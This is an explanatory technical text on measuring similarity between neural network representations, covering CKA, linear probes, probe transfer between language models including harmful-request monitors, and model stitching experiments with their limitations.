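This is direct evidence that similarity scores follow the information available in a network more closely than the information the network uses. Comparing probe accuracies has the same weakness, because a probe also measures what is available. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) makes the general point that decoding alone can't show that a task needs the decoded information. Showing that requires an intervention, such as removing the information.

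Linear probes can also miss information that a network uses. Suppose the task is to separate the indoor cat and the outdoor dog from the other two photographs. No linear probe on X classifies all four correctly, but a later nonlinear layer can easily compute the answer. A more powerful probe would also find it, but might do so with a computation that the network never performs.

Networks that make the same information available may still organize it differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with an extra loss that changed how the neurons grouped together. The changes in CKA and Procrustes weren't statistically significant, but the networks differed in how their outputs depended on the inputs and in how their neurons were connected.

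### Moving a probe from one language model to another

The transfer test has a practical purpose because developers now use probes to monitor language models. If a probe still works on a new version of the model, they don't have to label data and train another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

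To show that reading activations added something, the probes had to beat a classifier that saw only the prompt's text. The comparison used AUC, the probability of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts deliberately contain alarming words, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's. On OR-Bench, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

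The probes therefore still worked on the successor model, and they made the same mistakes. Nobody could have predicted this from CKA, because it ignores rotations, which can make a fixed probe fail. But a working probe doesn't show that the successor responds to harmful requests as its base model did. In Kadadekar's quantized models, refusals fell sharply even though the direction associated with refusal barely changed.

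Using one model's probe on a model from a different family requires an alignment map. If the linear map Mh + b estimates model A's activation from model B's activation h, then A's probe w gives the score wᵀ(Mh + b) = (Mᵀw)ᵀh + wᵀb. Moving the probe through the map therefore amounts to using Mᵀw as a new probe on B. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this rule and fits its maps without any texts about the concept being probed. A transferred probe can then work only as far as both models encode the concept along directions that the map connects, but it can succeed even if the models differ everywhere else.

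Fitting the map on task labels would undermine the test, because a map between two layers of 512 neurons has more than 260,000 parameters and could learn the task itself. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) avoids this by fitting a linear map on generic text. A fixed classifier applied through the map kept most of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the second model's full labeled data.

Such maps worked only near the top of the network. In a related test, the second model's output layer used the mapped activations to answer 100 exam questions. Moving the map back by one block reduced the score from 70 to 67 when mapping Qwen to Llama, and from 58 to 0 when mapping Llama to Qwen. A successful transfer at one layer is therefore weak evidence that transfer will work at other layers, or even in the reverse direction.

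Probes have also transferred successfully between smaller models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a trained map to apply a probe from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to the version with 160 million, where it performed almost as well as a probe trained directly on the larger model.

The comparison also depends on how the probe is chosen. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) covers 42 pairs of language models and scores the translated activations in two ways. The first uses the receiving model's best probe, and the second tries the probes from all of the receiving model's layers and selects the one that does best on labeled validation data. The second method suits someone who wants a working monitor, but it is weaker evidence that two models match because it uses labels to choose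 the probe.

### Tasks and inputs the probes leave out

A few probes test only a small part of a wide layer. Ten yes-or-no linear probes on a layer of 512 neurons depend on at most ten directions, so removing the other 502 would not change any of their answers. GULP covers far more tasks, but only linear ones, and a large penalty makes it largely insensitive to directions with little variance, as CKA is.

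More probes don't help with untested inputs. If two probes agree on 3,000 random inputs, they could still disagree on one input in a thousand from the same source, at the usual 95% confidence level. Their agreement sets no limit on how often they disagree on inputs from other sources. The network with an extra neuron for small yellow squares would pass every probe test on pictures without such squares, and an alignment map fitted on those pictures would give the neuron no weight.

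Probes can be tested on unusual inputs if someone can collect or generate them. Nanda and colleagues' generated images would suit this test because they change what one network ignores. Researchers could train probes on ordinary photographs and compare their predictions on the generated images to see whether the differences that STIR detects affect a particular task.

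## Comparing networks by joining their layers

A probe tests what a new classifier can read from a representation. Stitching replaces the new classifier with the later layers of another trained network, so it tests whether one network's representation can stand in for another's. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). It usually works like this:

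1. Take two trained networks and freeze all their weights.
2. Keep the early layers of one network (the front model) and the later layers of the other (the end model).
3. Insert a small map that turns the front model's activations into inputs for the end model.
4. Train only this map, usually on the task that both networks learned.
5. Compare the stitched network with the intact end model on test inputs.

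Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, express the result as a stitching penalty:

    penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the end model

The penalty is negative if the front model's layers work better than the layers they replace. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that swapping the layers lowers accuracy by at most 3 points, whereas a drop in CKA from 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't correspond to any fixed loss of accuracy.

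The two measures disagree on the photograph example. The stretched representation Y scores only 0.47 against X, but a map that undoes the stretching joins it to X's head with no penalty. The copy of X without its second neuron scores 0.97, but no map can join it to a head that sorts indoor from outdoor photographs.

### Keeping the map weak

A powerful map could learn the task by itself, and then any two networks would seem compatible. For convolutional networks, researchers therefore use a 1×1 convolution. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of positions, each with several channels. The 1×1 convolution applies the same linear map to the channels at every position and doesn't mix information between positions. For an 8-by-8 grid with 64 channels, it has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, compared with nearly 17 million for an unrestricted linear map. For transformers, researchers usually apply the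 same linear map to every token.

Bansal and colleagues tried wider convolutions in the stitching layer, up to 9×9, and found little change in the stitched network's error. They also joined the early layers of an untrained network to the later layers of a trained one. Error rose only a little when the networks were joined at one of the first few layers, but it rose a lot at later layers, so the stitching layer could not make up for many untrained layers.

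The performance of a stitched network depends on the kind of map that joins its layers, as well as the map's number of parameters. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), stitched networks nearly matched the originals when the map could be any linear map of the channels plus a shift. Reduced-rank maps, which pass on only a limited number of directions, did much worse. They even did worse than maps that only reorder and rescale channels, which have fewer parameters.

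### Where stitching and CKA disagree

Bansal and colleagues compared networks that differed in random initialization, training method, amount of data or width. The networks were usually compatible when stitched together, even when their CKA was low.

| Networks compared | CKA | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | Varies, can be 0 | Penalty of up to 3 points |
| Trained with and without labels, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer | Penalty of up to 3 points |
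| Trained on 5,000 and on 25,000 images | As low as 0 | Layers trained on more images reduce the error |
| A quarter of the normal width and double the normal width | 0.7 to 0.9 | Wider layers improve thinner networks, but not the reverse |

The networks trained without labels learned their representations from unlabeled images and used labels only for a final linear classifier. On ImageNet, layers from such networks could also replace the early layers of an ordinary network, with a penalty of at most about 5 points.

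Bansal and colleagues conclude that CKA is sensitive to differences that don't matter for the task, such as added random features, which a stitching map can discard. They think the results support the idea that successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

All these disagreements involve low or moderate CKA scores, so they don't test whether networks with high scores behave alike. The paper does describe one high-scoring case, in which the positions in a layer's grid are scrambled in the same way for every image. CKA with the original stays at exactly 1, but the next convolution depends on which positions are adjacent, and a 1×1 map can't restore the original arrangement.

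One experiment suggests that stitching can detect a difference that CKA misses. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with some or all of the labels replaced at random, then stitched their early layers into a normally trained network. The first half of the layers worked about as well as the originals when 10% or 50% of the labels were random, but not when all of them were. Davari and colleagues had found fairly high CKA between the early layers of normally trained networks and those trained on random labels. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the two studies used different networks and layers.

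Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, independently reached similar conclusions about networks trained from different random starts. Their worst result came from joining 20-layer ResNets after the first layer, which kept 80% of the end model's accuracy. Most other joins kept nearly all of it. The stitched networks did better when both original networks were wider.

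They also stitched a network to itself, using a map that initially changed nothing. They trained the map to lower the CKA between its output and the original activations while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. For comparison, the average CKA in their ordinary stitching experiments with ResNets was 0.92.

Another experiment restricted the map to 4, 8 or 16 directions. A map trained on the task clearly beat one that kept as much of the variance as possible. The directions with the most variance, which dominate CKA, are therefore not always the most useful.

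Csiszárik and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which a network's CKA with its earlier self stayed constant as it learned new tasks, while its accuracy on the old tasks dropped drastically. Stitching the updated network's early layers to the old network's later layers could show whether the representation still held the information needed for the old tasks.

### Three targets for training the map

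Step 4 leaves open what the map should aim for. Researchers have mainly used three targets:

- The true labels. Training rewards any way of getting correct answers from the end model, including ways that the end model never uses on its own.
- The end model's outputs. The stitched network has to reproduce the end model's answers, including its mistakes, but the activations in between can still be unlike any that the end model normally produces.
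- The end model's activations at the joint. The map has to reproduce what the end model's own early layers would have supplied, and nobody looks at the output until the map is finished.

The first two targets tend to make networks look too similar. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that training on labels estimates how much usable information about the task is in the end model's representation but not in the front model's. This estimate can be close to zero even if the two networks get their information from different parts of the image.

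Matching activations directly can make networks look more different than they are, because an error in a direction that the later layers ignore counts as much as an equal error in a direction they depend on. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the accuracy of directly matched networks collapsed at several layers where a map trained on the end model's outputs worked almost perfectly.

With direct matching, a linear map can be calculated in one step by least squares, whereas the other two targets require training. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that stitching therefore requires more computation than other measures, and that the randomness of training makes the result less stable.

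Csiszárik and colleagues also started from the least-squares map, which is fitted to match the end model's activations, and trained it toward the end model's outputs. This training improved the stitched network but lowered CKA between the map's output and those activations.

### Late layers stitched into early positions

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained all 16 ResNets that have one or two blocks in each of four stages. Every network was over 90% accurate on CIFAR-10. They then stitched every block of each network into every block of every other, not only into its counterpart, resizing the grids where necessary.

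A late layer could be stitched into almost any earlier position with accuracy near 90%, although each layer had been expected to fit only one or two layers at a similar depth. Stitching an early layer into a later position usually failed. Untrained networks gave low accuracy nearly everywhere, so the stitching map alone could not explain the high accuracy.

Hernandez and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that the map only has to pass on each image's class. A late layer has already clustered the images by class, and the map can send each cluster to activations that the end model classifies correctly. The other is that the map "hacks" the end model by supplying activations that are unlike real ones but still produce the right output. Both explanations can be true, since a map can pass on the class without producing realistic activations.

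To test for hacking, they measured the distance between the map's output and the activations the end model normally receives. This distance was usually larger than for a map trained to match those activations, but by less than they had expected, and they considered the test inconclusive.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its activations on ordinary images from those on unfamiliar images. When they trained the stitching map on the task, the detector could often completely separate the map's output from normal activations. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself, where a map that changes nothing would have been perfect. When they instead matched activations directly and the stitched network was accurate, the map's output looked normal.

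They also repeated the layer-matching test that made CKA popular and added an easier one, in which a layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network. The table shows the share of layers identified correctly in ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViTs).

| Measure | Itself, ResNet | Itself, ViT | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
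| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Stitching, map trained on the task | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |

The transformers have 12 blocks, so random guessing would find the matching block 8.3% of the time. Some failures of task-trained stitching may be less serious than they look, because when most stitched networks are almost as accurate as the original, tiny differences in accuracy decide which layer ranks first. But a measure that gives nearly the same score to every layer isn't much use for telling layers apart.

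Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a compromise between comparing activations and comparing performance. They checked it with tests modeled on those of Ding and colleagues, using linear probes to measure function. When they deleted small principal components, the rank correlation with the change in probe accuracy was 0.86 to 0.92 for the accuracy of directly matched networks and 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. When they varied the layer and random start, the two measures did about equally well. Direct matching therefore responds better than CKA to lost information, at least in image classifiers.

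### Colors, noise and bird song

The strongest objection to stitching is that it can succeed between networks that have nothing relevant in common. Smith, Mannering and Marcu tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), using handwritten digits on colored backgrounds. They trained one network to recognize digits on randomly colored backgrounds, and another to recognize the background color behind random digits. They then trained the stitching map on images in which each digit always had its own color, so both networks could do the task.

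With the color network as the front model, the stitched network was 99.9% accurate, compared with 97.8% for the intact digit network. By the usual standard, the two networks were fully compatible, although one had learned to use color and the other shape.

The four photographs show how this can happen. Suppose the front model represents only whether a photograph is indoors or outdoors, and the end model's head recognizes cats. If all four photographs are in the training set, no map can do better than guessing. If the training set contains only a cat indoors and a dog outdoors, a map that makes the first neuron positive for indoor photographs classifies both correctly. The stitched network would then classify an indoor dog as a cat.

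In this experiment, the color network might have passed on some information about the digits' shapes without using it. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by removing the digits. They trained the front model on plain patches of color, used a network trained on grayscale digits as the end model, and trained the map to assign each color to one of the ten digit classes. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every joint, while the digit network on its own was 99.0% accurate on digits.

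They went further and replaced the front model with random noise. They generated a random vector for each class, added noise to make many examples, and trained a map from these examples into the end model. Other tests used networks trained on different kinds of data. The table lists the top accuracies and the data used to train the map.

| Front model | End model | Data used to train the map | Stitched network | End model on its own task |
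|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background colors | Digits on random colors | Digits with matching colors | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| Plain color patches | Grayscale digits | Color patches | 100% | 99.0% |
| None (clusters of noise) | ImageNet photographs | 1,000 clusters of noise | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | Bird song | Ten classes of photographs | 88.4% | 78.0% |

For the first row, the end model's accuracy is on the digits with matching colors.

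In the last three rows, the map learned a task that the end model had never been trained to do, so the two accuracies in each row come from different data. A score of 100% against 99.0% therefore does not mean that the stitched network is better at recognizing digits. In a similar test, Smith and colleagues cut a digit network in two, stitched it back together and trained the map so that the network labeled every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. This also worked, especially at later layers.

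Training on a new task strengthens the conclusion because a patch of red looks nothing like a handwritten digit, so the success can't come from shared knowledge of digits. But people who use stitching to compare networks normally train the map on a task that both networks learned, and only the first row follows that practice. The other rows show that a successful stitch doesn't require shared information, but not how often an ordinary comparison is misleading.

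The bird-song result is also weaker than it sounds. The stitched network reached only 15.4% accuracy at the first joint, and it beat the bird-song network only when the joint was just before the output layer. That layer is linear, so the map and the layer together can form any linear classifier, as long as the layer's ten rows of weights are independent. The 88.4% is therefore what a linear probe on the ImageNet network could achieve, whatever the end model had learned. The noise result is harder to explain away, because the clusters reached 96.6% accuracy even when two blocks of the ImageNet network had been replaced and the remaining blocks still had to process the clusters.

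Smith and colleagues think stitching succeeds when the front model's representation separates the classes into clusters, whatever the clusters are based on. This explanation fits their finding that accuracy in a digit network fell from 99.7% to 96.0% when they made the clusters of noise more spread out.

Bansal and colleagues' control, which tests untrained networks, would have revealed the problem in the color experiments. Untrained front models also reached 100% on the color patches, and they beat the intact digit network on the digits with matching colors. A test that an untrained network can pass doesn't show what a trained one has learned. Smith and colleagues reply that this result supports their explanation, since colors stay separate even after passing through random layers. The control could also miss the problem on a harder task, where an untrained network might fail while a network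 that had learned a misleading clue still passed.

The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that a negative penalty shows which representation is better. The color-patch network was only 68.6% accurate on the digits with matching colors. Replacing its first layers with the digit network's raised this to 98.5%, which suggests that the digit network's layers are better. But replacing the digit network's first layers with the color-patch network's also raised accuracy, from 97.8% to 99.9%. Stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, so the map itself must have improved accuracy.

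### Training the map on identically represented inputs

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025; final version 2026) propose replacing each training photograph with an image that the front model represents almost identically. They make this image by adjusting random pixels, as Nanda and colleagues did. They train the map on these images, using the intact end model's outputs or activations as the target, and test the stitched network on ordinary photographs.

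Suppose the front model responds only to color and the end model only to shape. An image generated from a red seven will be red, but its shape may be meaningless. If the end model labels this image a three, the map learns to turn the front model's activations for red into the end model's activations for a three. The stitched network then classifies a real red seven as a three, while the intact end model classifies it as a seven. If both models respond to shape, the generated image still has the features of a seven, and the map learns to turn the front model's activations for a seven into the end model's activations for a seven.

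The target has to come from the end model because the front model can't distinguish the generated images from the photographs, so a map trained on the true labels would learn the same thing from either. The team used training on labels as a check, and it gave much the same results with both kinds of images. This showed that the generated images had kept the information the front model needed to identify the classes.

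The main experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. To compare a stitched network with the intact end model, the team used a score based on all the class probabilities, which reaches 100% only if the two networks give identical probabilities. The end model was always the same, and the front model was one of four:

- the end model itself
- a network with a different random start
- a network that had learned its representation without labels
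- a network trained on images with added colored pixels that gave away the class

The last network had learned a shortcut that relied on the added pixels, and without them it did only slightly better than chance. For this network, the team trained and tested the map on images with the pixels, so that both networks had the clues they relied on.

With ordinary training images, agreement was high at the deep layers for every target and all four front models, including the shortcut network. Matching activations directly therefore does not solve the problem that Smith and colleagues raised. With the generated images, agreement for the shortcut network quickly fell to chance. Agreement for the other front models fell in the expected order, with the smallest drop for the end model itself.

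The team also tested whether the map could learn to use the telltale pixels, which neither network had learned to use. They stitched a network trained on ten ImageNet classes into the CIFAR-10 network, using images with these pixels. They compared agreement on test images with the correct pixels and on test images with pixels for other classes. Maps trained on ordinary images relied on the pixels with every target. For maps trained on generated images with a target from the end model, this reliance was often close to zero.

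Robust networks gave a similar result. Balogh and Jelasity had earlier used stitching to argue that standard and adversarially trained networks are functionally similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues also found high agreement between them on ordinary images, but when they trained the map on generated images, the two types differed clearly. Pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other combination, which matches what Nanda and colleagues found by measuring CKA on such images.

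Athanasiadis and colleagues compared their method with CKA on both ordinary and generated images. Both CKA and stitching showed differences on the generated images that they had missed on ordinary ones. But CKA on the generated images sometimes differed considerably from agreement after stitching. Using generated images therefore improves both measures, but it doesn't make them interchangeable. The comparison appears only in plots, so it doesn't show how much behavior varies at a given CKA score.

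The method requires a new set of images for each front model and each joint. Adjusting each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images 200 times takes 10 million adjustments for one joint. The main conclusions also held for VGG-16 and two vision transformers, and for larger images from 100 ImageNet classes. But on the larger images, stitching one transformer to itself failed to find the obvious solution when the target was the transformer's own outputs. The experiments covered only image classifiers.

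There is also no independent measure of the correct score. The order of the four front models is intuitive, but we can't intuit how far agreement should fall for two ordinary networks with different random initializations. As with Nanda and colleagues' results for standard networks, a low score may reflect only how the networks react to images that no camera would produce.

### How to interpret success and failure

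A successful stitch shows that the end model's later layers can perform the task using the front model's representation, given this particular map and inputs like those tested. That is enough for someone who wants to build a working network out of parts. But a successful stitch doesn't show that the two networks use the same features, because the map may have connected one set of clusters to another.

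Nor does it test the front model's own head, which the stitched network leaves out.

Stitching gives stronger evidence if the map was fitted to the end model's activations, an untrained front model fails the same test, and the stitching works in both directions. The evidence is stronger still if the networks continue to agree after training on identically represented inputs, because this makes it much less likely that the front model discards information the end model uses.

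A stitch can fail because the front model's representation lacks information that the end model needs, because the map was too restricted, or because training didn't find a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues therefore treat stitched performance as a lower bound. When they trained maps from 50 random starts, some got stuck with poor results, while starting from the least-squares solution was reliable.

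Stitching a network to itself helps separate these explanations. A perfect map exists in that case, so any drop in accuracy must come from the training procedure or from limits on the map. For example, when Smith and colleagues penalized large weights in the map too strongly, even a network stitched to itself fell to about 10% accuracy at some joints.

Once those explanations are ruled out, a failed stitch is more informative than a successful one. Training on the task optimizes the map to get good answers from the end model, even by supplying activations that the end model would never normally receive. Balogh and Jelasity therefore accept task-trained stitching as evidence that two networks are different, but not as evidence that they are similar. If two layers had a CKA of 0.99 and such a stitch still failed, they would differ in a way that matters for the task despite their high score.
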